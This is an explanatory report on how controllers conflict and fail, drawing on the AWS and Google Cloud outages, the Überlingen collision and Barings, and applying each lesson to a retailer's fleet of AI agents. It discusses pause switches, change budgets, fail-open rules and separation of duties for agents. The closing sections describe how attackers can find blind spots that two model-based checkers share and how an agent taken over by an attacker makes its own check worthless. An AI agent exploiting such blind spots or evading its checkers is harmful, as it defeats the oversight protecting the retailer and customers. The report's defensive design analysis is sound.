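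2. A runs into unusually long delays and has to retry several endpoints. The Planner meanwhile produces many newer plans, up to plan 140.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 140 and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
4. B starts the clean-up.
5. A reaches the regional endpoint and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. Its check from step 1 is now out of date.
6. B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old, although the endpoint is using it.

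The last step removed every address for the regional endpoint. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

The lock allowed only one Enactor to write to an endpoint at a time, but it did not stop an Enactor with an older plan from writing last. The check compared plans only once, before a long series of writes. Repeating the comparison in each write would have prevented step 5. If the clean-up had checked whether a plan was in use, customers would have got addresses from an old plan, which is usually better than getting none.

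This was a direct conflict between controllers with the same goal. Conflicting targets caused the trouble in the mobile-network examples, but the Enactors differed only in how recent their information was. Letting one Enactor write while two stay on standby would be closer to disjoint authority. However, if a standby took over because the first Enactor was slow, the first could still finish its old write, so it has to lose its access before the standby starts. The same applies when a retailer moves a refund ceiling from one controller to another.

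Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) notes that the failure involved a combination of five mechanisms meant to improve reliability: redundant Enactors, locks, clean-up, all-or-nothing updates and rollback. After the outage, AWS engineers built a formal model of the system and found that changes made after the original design had introduced the fault, so a formal check at the design stage would have missed it.

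The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* points out that AWS's summary leaves out why the first Enactor was slow and whether similar incidents had happened before. AWS calls the interaction unlikely, but outsiders can't judge how unlikely without that information.

Engineers took 50 minutes to identify DNS as the source of the problem. According to Howard, DNS queries returned a successful reply without an address instead of an error. The plans also had long random identifiers, which are hard for tired people to compare. Surfing Complexity reports that the responders spent 15 minutes searching alerts for the one that revealed the cause. Engineers had restored the DNS records by 2:25 AM. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

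### Health checks on machines without network settings

The DynamoDB outage also disrupted EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software keeps a lease on each physical server by checking in with it every few minutes, and these checks depend on DynamoDB. Leases expired during the outage, and a server without one can't accept new virtual machines. When DynamoDB returned, the software had so many leases to renew that the renewals timed out before they finished, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which restored all the leases by 5:28 AM.

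New virtual machines could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. The load balancers' health checker brought these machines into service before the settings arrived. Its checks alternated between failing and passing, even when the machines and load balancers were healthy. Each failure removed capacity from DNS, and the next pass restored it.

This switching put extra load on the health checker, which delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, which takes an entire Availability Zone out of a load balancer's DNS record. Failover is useful when the zone is down, but here it removed working capacity, and customers without enough capacity left got connection errors.

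The errors began at 5:30 AM, and AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36, engineers disabled automatic failover, which returned the healthy capacity to service and ended the errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 PM, shortly after EC2 recovered. In the meantime, they accepted that a real zone failure would need a manual response.

*Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering (its term for running large services using software engineering), also recommends turning off a struggling service's health checks for a while when this can help it stabilize. For example, half of the service's programs might still be starting up while the other half are overloaded and about to fail their health checks. Restarting the overloaded programs would leave even fewer to do the work.

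The problem was that the health checker treated a failed check as a broken machine, not that another controller was competing for the load balancers' capacity. Other controllers also acted on the same bad results. At Lambda, an AWS service that runs customers' code on demand, failed health checks caused machines to be terminated while EC2 was still having trouble supplying replacements.

Google's chapter on automation gives a more destructive example of a misleading measurement. Engineers had set up a large database to run faster by leaving the first disk on each machine unused. A year later, an automated program treated machines with an unused first disk as empty and instantly wiped all the data, though Google had other copies. A retailer's behavior controller could make a similar mistake if it treated a missing refund log as a day without refunds.

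### Limiting how much a controller can remove

Even if AWS made the health checks more accurate, some later fault would probably cause wrong results again. It therefore planned a "velocity control" that limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a zone failover. The summary doesn't give the size of the limit.

A made-up example shows the tradeoff. Suppose a load balancer spreads traffic evenly across three zones, each able to handle 100 requests per second, and the health checker reports that two zones have failed. The table shows how many requests fail each second.

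| Situation | Requests per second | Failures without a limit | Failures if the controller can remove only one zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, busy day | 180 | 80 | 0 |
| Two zones really down, busy day | 180 | 80 | 90 |
| Two zones really down, quiet night | 90 | 0 | 45 |

On a busy day, the limit prevents all the failures a false alarm would cause and does little harm if the alarm is real. On a quiet night, it makes half the requests fail even though the one healthy zone could have handled them all. In the table, an overloaded zone keeps serving 100 requests per second, but in practice it might crash, which would make the limit more valuable.

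Google's book on security and reliability suggests giving automation a change budget to reduce the harm from a real alarm. Once the automation has used the budget, a person must either increase it or choose a different response. In the example, the load balancer could remove the first zone immediately, and an engineer would decide whether to remove the second.

Google has used limits like these for years, partly because of accidents described in the slides *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018). An engineer tried to erase the disks of one rack of machines in Google's content delivery network, which stores copies of data close to users, but a faulty query selected every machine in the network. Users' queries slowed down, and the manual clean-up took two days. In another accident, a script for retired network switches marked all of Google's working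 tunneling load balancers as retired because the underlying data had changed, and the load balancers kept serving traffic only because they had not received a command to stop.

These accidents had different causes, but in both, a program could act on far too many machines at once. Google therefore built a shared service that other automation consults before acting. A program submits the machine it wants to change and what it intends to do, and the service approves or refuses with a reason. Its rules include:

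- **Rate limits:** at most 1 percent of a data center's tunneling load balancers can be retired per hour.
- **Concurrency limits:** at most 5 percent of a data center's content delivery machines can be rebooting at once.
- **Condition checks:** a machine can reboot only if it has no virtual machines running on it.
- **Automatic braking:** upgrades stop if recent ones broke the equipment.

Perot and Schulman report that the service has prevented many outages but give no count. Because a bad rule could itself cause an outage, Google tests the rules, introduces them gradually, and has a button to turn the service off.

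The retailer could similarly limit how many agent copies the health controller removes. Limiting how many agents the behavior controller can pause would be riskier. If a flawed instruction made every agent pay improper refunds, a rule that let only 5 percent of them stop at a time would leave most of them paying. It would be safer to let the behavior controller stop them all and alert a person, then limit how quickly they restart.

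### How Google Cloud's quota checker failed everywhere

Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check that each incoming request has permission and is within quota, a limit on how much of a service the customer can use. Ventrata, a customer whose checkout and payments were affected by the outage, reproduces Google's full incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

On May 29, 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check and released the code region by region. The faulty part of the code could run only after a certain policy change, so the gradual release never tested it. The check had an emergency off switch, which Google calls a red button, but no feature flag, which would have let Google turn the check on gradually, starting with internal projects. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault before it affected customers.

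At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on June 12, a policy update with blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads. Google copies quota data around the world almost immediately, so the blank fields reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed trying to read them, restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished turning off the faulty check everywhere within 40. Smaller regions began to recover first. In larger regions, the copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded their database. The copies lacked randomized exponential backoff, in which each program waits longer after every failed attempt and adds a random delay so that the programs don't all retry at once. In us-central1, one of the largest regions, engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases. Service Control took up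 to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully there.

According to a preliminary report from Google (2025), the whole incident lasted three hours and affected more than 70 Google Cloud products, including its login and permission system and the service that gives customers access to Gemini models. Customers' existing virtual machines and other basic infrastructure kept running.

Google had released the code in stages, but not the data that activated it. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, an appendix to the site reliability book, had already called for releasing both in stages, starting with a small share of traffic. It also recommends that someone monitor each stage and reverse the change if anything unexpected happens, before looking for the cause. After the outage, Google committed to rolling out global data changes gradually enough to detect problems, and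 to putting every change to critical programs behind a feature flag that is off by default.

The same applies to an agent fleet. If the retailer tests a new refund checker on 1 percent of its agents, it should also start with 1 percent when it later changes the refund ceiling or the written procedure. Otherwise, the new setting could trigger a fault in every agent at once.

### Failing open and failing closed

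Because Service Control crashed, Google Cloud rejected requests from customers who were within their limits. In effect, it failed closed, which means that actions stop when the system that checks them is down. If it had failed open, requests would have gone through without the quota check. Google's book on security and reliability illustrates the choice with a list of who may access a system. If the list fails to load, a system built for availability lets everyone in, and one built for security lets no one in.

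Google decided to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that Service Control can still serve requests when a check fails. Failing open makes sense for quotas, since a few hours of extra use would probably cost Google less than a global outage. It would be dangerous for permissions, because strangers could get access to private data. Google's report doesn't specify whether permission checks will fail open too. An operator with separate cost and behavior loops can give each its own failure rule.

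A simple calculation can help choose the rule. Let *q* be the share of requests that the controller would rightly refuse, *H* the loss from allowing one of these, and *V* the loss from refusing a legitimate request. Failing open costs less when

*qH* < (1 − *q*)*V*, or equivalently *q* < *V*/(*H* + *V*).

Suppose the retailer's cost controller saves $0.10 by blocking a wasteful model call and loses $1 in service by blocking a useful one. Failing open is then better unless more than 91 percent of calls are wasteful. For refunds, suppose each improper payment loses $240 and delaying a legitimate one costs $5 in goodwill. Failing open is then better only if fewer than about 2 percent of claims are improper. Even if the share is normally lower than that, it could rise quickly once people find out that nobody is checking.

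The retailer's cost loop should therefore usually fail open, and its refund check should fail closed. Failing open needs a backstop, because one agent stuck in a loop could waste far more than $0.10. A fixed spending limit at the model vendor would still work if the cost controller crashed. Failing closed doesn't have to stop the whole agent, which can keep answering questions and looking up orders while refunds wait in a queue.

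Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had an outage on the same day as Google. A storage service that many of its products used for configuration and login data depended partly on an outside cloud provider that had failed. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the disruption lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes. According to Cloudflare's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025), its access-control product rejected every login that required checking a person's identity. This locked out legitimate users, but letting everyone in would have been worse for many customers.

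When the controller still works but its data is bad, there is a better option than either. Google's site reliability book advises designing systems to reject implausible settings, keep using the previous ones and alert a person. Service Control could have done this when it received the blank fields. Howard similarly recommends that errors leave systems frozen in their current state. If the retailer's refund ceiling arrives blank, the agents should keep the old $300 limit until someone approves a new one.

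The failure rule also has to cover incorrect responses. AWS designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the October outage, the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass never started and the site blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases for almost three hours.

AWS's *Update the target group health settings for your Network Load Balancer* describes a broader rule for load balancers, which send traffic to all machines when too few pass their health checks. Failing open this way is sensible because widespread failures may mean that the checks are wrong, and if every machine really is down, sending traffic to them does little further harm. A behavior controller shouldn't copy this rule, because if most agents suddenly fail their refund checks, a fault shared by the agents is at least as likely as a faulty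 checker, and allowing all the refunds could be very expensive.

### Keeping manual control available

People ended both outages by overriding automation, but the failures had disrupted some of the tools they needed. At AWS, engineers had to restore DynamoDB access for key internal tools before they could continue the recovery. At Google, the public status system went down, so the company could not post its first report for about an hour. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it also ran on Google Cloud.

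Google's security and reliability book therefore advises companies to prevent automation from disabling the services that staff use for repairs, and to keep alternatives that have few dependencies and test them regularly. The retailer's pause switch could fail when someone needs it if it runs on the same machines as the agents or needs the same login service.

An override can also stay in place after the emergency ends. AWS's engineers restored failover by hand after EC2 recovered. In the system that Perot and Schulman describe, staff can force an approval or turn off a rule, but each override expires automatically after a maximum duration. An agent operator who turns off a faulty refund check to clear a queue would benefit from a similar time limit.

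Overrides also carry risks. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a YouTube outage in which engineers tried to reduce load and instead caused a cascading failure. Google concluded that the risk of a remedy should be proportionate to the severity of the outage. Pausing one agent is a reasonable response to a few suspicious refunds, while shutting down the fleet may be justified if the company is losing money quickly.

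People also need practice, because good automation leaves them few chances to run a system by hand. Google warns that operators can lose both their skills and their understanding of the system as a result, and recommends regular drills. AWS had no established procedure for the EC2 recovery in October and is now building tests for that process.

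## The Überlingen collision: two safety controllers with opposite orders

On the night of July 1, 2002, an air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian airliner over southern Germany to descend, while an onboard program instructed them to climb. The crew had 36 seconds to choose, whereas the engineers at AWS and Google had minutes or hours to decide whether to override a program. The crew descended, but the program on a cargo plane approaching from their left had also ordered a descent. The two aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

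The fullest account of the collision is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. The BFU reconstructed the events from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings.

### The last minute

The airliner, a Tupolev carrying 69 people, was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. The cargo plane, a Boeing 757 with two pilots, was flying north to Brussels. Both were at about 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at a right angle. One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

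| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | The onboard systems warn both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | His message ends, and the onboard systems order the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | He repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | The Boeing's system orders a faster descent |
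| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but he doesn't hear it |
| 8 | The Tupolev's system orders a faster climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot who had no duties on this flight pointed out that the onboard system was ordering a climb, and the instructor in command replied that the air traffic controller was guiding them down. The discussion ended when the controller ordered the descent a second time. The BFU believes the crew would have followed the onboard system if the controller had not spoken first.

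### How the onboard systems coordinated

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. It works independently of equipment on the ground:

1. Each system sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders automatically reply with their altitude.
2. It works out the other aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes and its direction from a directional antenna. Every second, it recalculates how long remains until the aircraft are closest.
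3. At high altitude, it warns the crew when about 48 seconds remain. If the aircraft are still going to pass too close at about 35 seconds, it orders a climb or descent.
4. The two systems coordinate their first orders, so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

The Boeing was roughly 50 feet lower, so its system ordered the descent to keep the two paths from crossing. Specialists at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, later simulated the encounter and found that the two systems' orders would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately.

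The air traffic controller could not see the orders because no automatic link sent them to the ground, so he depended on the crews to report them by radio. The Boeing crew made its report 23 seconds after the order. The captain had briefly been flying alone while the copilot returned from the lavatory, and then the air traffic controller's exchange with the Tupolev occupied the frequency. Both Boeing pilots started talking at once, which garbled the first part of the report, and the second part coincided with another aircraft's call to the next workstation.

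Radar didn't help either, because the display updated only every 12 seconds. Twenty seconds before the collision, it showed the Boeing just 100 feet below its assigned altitude, which was within normal tolerance. The next update showed the descent with 8 seconds left, but by then the air traffic controller had seen the Tupolev start down, thought he had solved the problem, and turned to a third aircraft.

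### Two workable plans and one fatal combination

The air traffic controller's order came too late to maintain the required distance between the aircraft. Even so, the BFU concluded that it would have prevented the collision if the onboard systems had not reacted. Either plan would have worked if both aircraft had followed it:

| Tupolev follows | Boeing follows | Movement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
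| Air traffic controller | Its existing clearance | Tupolev descends, Boeing stays level | No collision |
| Onboard system | Onboard system | Tupolev climbs, Boeing descends | No collision |
| Air traffic controller | Onboard system | Both descend | Collision |

The Tupolev's crew received conflicting orders about altitude and chose one of them. That choice was safe only if the Boeing's crew followed the same plan, and they had received no order from the ground. A precedence rule therefore has to be the same in every cockpit. Choosing the most restrictive setting, as some data centers do, wouldn't help, because neither climbing nor descending is inherently more cautious.

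Giving the onboard systems precedence makes sense because they coordinate both aircraft, use newer information than the ground radar, and intervene only when ordinary traffic control has failed to keep the aircraft apart. The BFU calls them the "last line of defence" and argues that checking their orders with the ground could use up the time needed to carry them out.

### What the manuals told the crews

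The Tupolev crew could find support in their manual for following either air traffic control or TCAS. The manual described following air traffic control, along with watching the airspace, as the most important way to avoid a collision, and called TCAS an additional instrument. Elsewhere, it prohibited maneuvers opposite to a TCAS order, but a table presented the response to a "climb" order as a recommendation.

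The international rules had similar problems. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" when resolving a conflict. It also warned them never to maneuver against a TCAS order, but put the warning in an annex that mainly contains technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control but also required pilots to follow its orders without delay.

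A leaflet from Europe's joint aviation authorities more clearly advised pilots to follow TCAS if its order conflicted with one from the ground, but the leaflet had no legal force for either airline. The Boeing's crew had practiced TCAS maneuvers in a simulator, but the Tupolev's crew had not, because their airline had no simulator with the system. The airline said the crew had also never encountered a TCAS event in flight.

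### Missing protection on the ground

The air traffic controller should have noticed the conflict earlier. To keep the required separation, he needed to order the descent at least a minute before he did. Several protections that could have alerted him were missing or failed that night:

| Protection | What went wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A second air traffic controller | He had left to rest about 20 minutes earlier | One person covered two workstations and two radio frequencies |
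| Visual collision warning on the radar screen | Technical work had disabled it, and the air traffic controller didn't realize this | He lost an alert that would have come about 2.5 minutes before the collision |
| Audible collision warning | It sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed | Little, because he had already seen the conflict |
| Telephone lines | Technicians had switched off the main system, and the backup had a fault | Neighboring centers couldn't reach him, and his own failed calls distracted him |

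He was also guiding a delayed Airbus toward Friedrichshafen, a nearby airport, and tried seven times to telephone its tower. The center's manual required undivided attention for such an approach, so following it called for a second person. Management had tolerated single staffing at night for years. In May 2001, the same controller had let two aircraft get too close while working alone, and the investigation found that the lack of a second person had made the situation worse.

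### Leveson's overlaps and boundaries

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson treats poor coordination and communication among controllers as a separate category of accident cause, alongside problems with a controller's own operation and with its actuators. Überlingen fits this category well because both TCAS units worked as designed and the air traffic controller's order could have prevented the collision, but the combination of their instructions led to failure.

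The Tupolev's altitude was one of Leveson's overlap areas, because both the air traffic controller and TCAS could direct it. ICAO had tried to divide this authority by time. Once an aircraft left its assigned path to follow a TCAS order, the air traffic controller was no longer responsible for separating it from other affected aircraft, and once the crew reported the maneuver, he was not supposed to redirect it. But he relied on that radio report to know about the handover, so until it arrived he had every reason to think he was still in charge.

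The maintenance work, by contrast, created boundary areas. The departing supervisor thought the system manager would explain how the work affected the equipment, but the system manager briefed the air traffic controllers without mentioning the radar functions they would lose. Nobody was specifically assigned to tell neighboring centers that the telephones were off. Two extra staff members were in the control room to help with the work, but the air traffic controller didn't know their roles and never asked them for help.

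The boundary between Zurich and Karlsruhe, the neighboring center in Germany, was stricter. The radar system at Karlsruhe detected the conflict 128 seconds before the collision, and staff there tried to telephone Zurich eleven times. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible air traffic controller, whom they couldn't reach. Clear ownership created this gap, because the people with the information lacked the authority to use it. The BFU still defended their decision not to broadcast. It thought a broadcast would have confused everyone and very probably wouldn't have prevented the collision, and it couldn't establish whether either crew was listening to that frequency.

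Wong (2004), in *A STAMP model of the Überlingen aircraft collision accident*, applied Leveson's method to the air traffic controller and looked for the goals and motives behind errors. This is useful here because turning his attention back to the Airbus was reasonable if the controller believed the other two aircraft were safe. An automatic message about the TCAS orders could have corrected that belief, which better discipline alone would not have done.

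### One rule for every crew

In October 2002, three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS orders unless doing so would be too dangerous, even if a contrary instruction from air traffic control came before, during or after the order. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* notes that ICAO later adopted the principle that TCAS takes precedence.

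The BFU also recommended developing an automatic link that reports TCAS orders to air traffic controllers. The retailer needs both measures for its agents. If the behavior controller pauses an agent, the pause order should override any restart by the health controller, and the health controller should receive that order immediately.

A precedence rule can still fail if one crew ignores it, so engineers also improved the software's response to disobedience. The version on both aircraft, 7.0, could reverse its orders during an encounter, for example by telling the Boeing to climb after all. It did so only under these conditions:

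- At least 9 seconds had passed since the first order, and at least 4 remained before the predicted collision.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart vertically in the direction that suited the new orders.
- The new orders would produce a larger separation than the old ones, and one of more than 100 feet.

These conditions prevented frequent reversals, which could have made pilots distrust the system. But the Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost together, less than 100 feet apart, so the system did not reverse its orders. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. EUROCONTROL's analysis found that it would have reversed the orders and separated the aircraft, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed their new order.

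Version 7.1 later introduced better reversal logic. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) illustrates the improvement for encounters where one or both aircraft carry the system. (ACAS is the international name for such systems.) According to *TCAS II version 7.1*, crews don't notice the change, but it makes the system significantly safer. In December 2011, more than nine years after the collision, a European regulation required version 7.1 on larger aircraft. Current European Commission rules also allow a successor, ACAS Xa.

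### How much the system helps

TCAS contributed to the Überlingen collision, because the air traffic controller's order would probably have been enough to prevent it if the aircraft hadn't had TCAS. Even so, this independent safety loop lowers the overall risk of collision. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Safety Letter*, from the early 2000s, reports that the risk falls by a factor of 25 when both aircraft have the system and both crews follow it. For Europe as a whole, the overview *Airborne collision avoidance system* gives a reduction of about a factor of 5.

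The two estimates may rest on different methods, but a simple calculation shows how a few unprotected encounters could account for the difference. Suppose the system gives no protection in one encounter out of six and reduces the risk by a factor of 25 in the rest. The total risk is then

1/6 + (5/6 × 1/25) = 1/5

of what it would be without the system. Five-sixths of the remaining risk comes from the unprotected encounters, so making crews follow orders more reliably would help far more than improving the orders themselves.

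In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, crews did not follow 15 percent of TCAS orders. In 45 percent of those cases, the main reason was that they could see the other aircraft. The Tupolev's crew had also seen the Boeing, but the BFU found that they couldn't reliably judge its altitude or path in the dark. The survey put responses in the opposite direction at 6 percent.

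Pilots may misremember or leave out their mistakes, but radar recordings also show that crews often didn't fly TCAS orders correctly (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022). In these recordings, from the busiest part of European airspace, some aircraft flew every day with TCAS out of service or in a mode that gives warnings but no orders.

Ignoring a TCAS order can remove the last protection. EUROCONTROL examined 90 serious cases in which aircraft came too close. In two of the seven most severe, the crew didn't follow TCAS, every safety barrier failed, and only luck prevented a collision.

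EUROCONTROL and IATA recommend that pilots train regularly in simulators on realistic, unexpected scenarios. An agent operator has an easier option, because the harness can carry out a stop order without giving the agent a choice.

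## Separation of duties, from Barings Bank to a privileged AI agent

At Überlingen, two controllers gave one aircraft conflicting orders. Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, had the opposite problem. Nick Leeson ran its futures trading in Singapore and also supervised the office that recorded and settled his trades, so nobody independent checked them. The bank collapsed on February 26, 1995, with losses of £827 million.

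In July 1995, Britain's finance minister, Kenneth Clarke, presented Parliament with the official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Clarke said that Leeson began hiding unauthorized trades almost as soon as he took the job in 1992 (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, 1995).

### How Leeson turned losses into reported profits

A trading firm normally separates its front office, which makes trades, from its back office, which records them, confirms them with the other party and releases payments. The case study *Not Just One Man* compares Leeson to a cashier who also banks the day's takings, with nobody checking the deposit against the till receipts.

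Leeson's authorized strategy was fairly safe. Futures on the Nikkei, a Japanese share index, traded in both Osaka and Singapore. He was supposed to buy in the cheaper market and sell the same amount in the other, so the two positions offset each other. Instead, he bet on which way prices would move. He put the bets in account 88888, an error account of the kind firms use for trades they can't match immediately. He had a consultant remove the account from the daily reports to London.

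He also needed to show a profit, which he did as follows:

1. He traded between account 88888 and one of the bank's arbitrage accounts, which held the authorized trades, at the market price.
2. He told the back-office staff to record a different price.
3. The false price moved a profit into the arbitrage account and an equal loss into account 88888.

On January 23, 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 3,000 contracts at an average price of 17,810, but the settlement records listed the price as 18,815. Each point was worth 500 yen per contract, so the 1,005-point change created about 1.5 billion yen of false profit (3,000 × 1,005 × 500).

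Step 2 depended on Leeson's authority over the back office. Without it, he could still have made the bets, but someone else's records would have shown the losses. The case study gives the reported and actual results:

| Period | Reported profit | Actual loss | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
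| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |

In August 1994, internal auditors called Leeson's two roles "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing checks, and approving the reconciliations with the exchange and the bank. A regional manager told them that Leeson would give up these duties immediately, but he kept them all. The auditors had most of what Leveson requires of a controller, including a goal and a good model of the danger, but they had no way to enforce their recommendation.

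Acting on their advice might have saved the bank. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), Barings had about £350 million of capital at the end of 1994, so it might have survived its losses up to that point. Closing the remaining positions eventually brought total losses to £927 million.

### A second office that paid without checking

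Separating Leeson's two jobs would not have fixed everything. Most of the cash he needed to cover his losses came from London, so the bank already had a second party that could have stopped him. But as Hansard records, London sent the money without independently checking the requests or comparing them with any known trading position. Managers seem to have believed they were lending it to clients. They apparently never asked why these loans exceeded £300 million when the clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral.

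The Independent reports that the transfers had reached £742 million by the time Barings collapsed, and quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the failure to investigate them "played a major part in the collapse". London had some of the evidence, because account 88888 was missing from the daily reports but still appeared in a file about the deposits that the exchange required.

Leeson nominally reported to several managers, but the Reserve Bank of Australia notes that none of them seems to have had ultimate responsibility for monitoring him. This was a gap in the same sense as for the three control loops. The inquiry's lessons therefore included making a specific manager clearly responsible for every activity, as well as separating duties. A retailer that adds a refund approver needs someone other than the agent to approve payments, and someone responsible for noticing if the approver stops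 checking.

### From two keys to access rules

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists separation of privilege among its design principles for secure computers. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and one mistake, trick or betrayal is then not enough to open it, according to the passage quoted in Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*. The principle therefore covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. At Barings, London held the equivalent of a second key but used it whenever Leeson asked.

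David Clark and David Wilson turned the idea into rules for business software in a 1987 paper, which Katzke and Ruthberg (1989), in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, reprint. Clark and Wilson argued that military security concentrated on keeping data secret, whereas businesses cared more about keeping it correct. In a purchasing department, for example, four different people should request the goods, place the order, receive the delivery and authorize payment. Their rules include:

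- Only approved programs may change protected data.
- The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and someone checks that the list separates duties properly.
- Whoever approves a program or changes its entry on the list may not run that program.
- Every run adds a record to a log that programs can extend but not edit.

The argument for these rules resembles a mathematical induction. Suppose an audit finds that the data is valid, and that every approved program turns valid data into valid data. Then the data stays valid after any number of runs, as long as the programs run one at a time or behave as if they did. The weak point is the approval of programs, a mostly manual process that Clark and Wilson call complex and prone to error. They want to replace as much of it as possible with rules that the system enforces.

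Under these rules, the retailer's list would let an agent use the refund tool but not change the refund ceiling. The person who approves a new version of the tool could not use it to pay refunds. These rules are more detailed than disjoint authority, which specifies who controls each lever but not who may approve changes to the software behind it.

A list of names can still be misleading. At Barings, the back-office staff entered the false prices, so a list that barred Leeson from the settlement system could have looked sound. Whoever checks the list also has to check who gives orders to whom, which for agents means which of them can send instructions to others.

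Control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog from the US standards institute NIST, requires organizations to separate duties. They must identify and document which duties need separating, then set access rights to match. The people who manage access should not also manage the audit records. NIST advises organizations to consider all their systems together, because a violation can involve more than one. For example, an agent might have permission to create customer accounts in one system and pay refunds in another. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they would let the agent invent a customer and pay it.

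The same separation can apply to the documents an agent reads. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a procurement agent that approves a vendor using a risk limit the company replaced long ago. The paper's system gives people separate roles as viewers, editors and reviewers, and records which approved version of a document an agent used. The retailer could protect its written refund procedure this way. The experiments test how reliably the system selects documents, but not whether a second reviewer catches bad ones.

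### What a second checker adds

Suppose a checker misses 10 percent of harmful actions and wrongly stops 1 percent of good ones. Under disjoint authority, a single controller makes the check, so the whole system has the same error rates. If two such checkers must both approve an action and their mistakes are independent, the system misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of harmful actions and wrongly stops 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent of good ones.

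These rates are the same whether an action needs both checkers' approval or either checker can veto it, as long as both always respond. If a checker is down, an action that needs its approval waits, while an action that it could only veto goes ahead. The last two columns assume that each checker is independently unavailable 5 percent of the time.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed | Good actions stopped | Harmful actions missed, with downtime | Good actions stopped or delayed, with downtime |
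|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint authority: one controller can stop the action | 10% | 1% | 14.5% | 0.95% |
| Separation of duties: both parties must approve | 1% | 1.99% | 0.9% | 11.5% |
| Overlapping protection: either controller can stop the action | 1% | 1.99% | 2.1% | 1.89% |

When checkers are sometimes down, requiring both to approve an action (failing closed) lets through less than half as many harmful actions as letting either one block it (failing open), but it holds up about six times as many good ones.

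The table treats the agent's own decision to propose an action as one of the two checks under separation of duties. If an attacker has taken over the agent, that check is worthless, and an approver who is always available still misses 10 percent of harmful actions. That is much better than letting the agent approve its own actions, which lets all of them through.

Whether a second checker is worthwhile depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 refund claims, of which 100 are improper. As in the earlier example, an improper payment loses $240 and delaying a legitimate one costs $5. Adding a second checker that is always available catches 9 more improper claims, which saves $2,160. It also delays 98 more legitimate refunds, which costs $490. Before counting its own cost, the second checker reduces total losses if more than about 0.23 percent of claims are improper.

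### When both checkers miss the same thing

All of this depends on the two checkers making their mistakes independently. Suppose a share *b* of harmful actions always fools both, and their remaining mistakes are independent. If each checker still misses 10 percent overall, the share that both miss is

*b* + (0.1 − *b*)² / (1 − *b*)

| Harmful actions that always fool both | Harmful actions the pair misses |
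|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the second checker catches nothing that the first one misses, but it can still stop good actions. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot doesn't help much either. With a shared blind spot of 5 percent, a third checker reduces the miss rate only from 5.3 to 5.0 percent.

Attackers make the problem worse because they can look for the shared blind spot and use it repeatedly. A pair that misses 5 percent of harmful actions in a test could miss nearly all of them in a deliberate attack.

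Independence therefore needs a checkable definition. For filters that inspect data moving between secure systems, NIST requires independent filters to have different code bases, different supporting libraries and separate running processes. Its example is two image filters from different vendors. Two copies of one language model would fail this test, even with different instructions. Models from different vendors would pass it but could still share weaknesses if they were trained on similar data.

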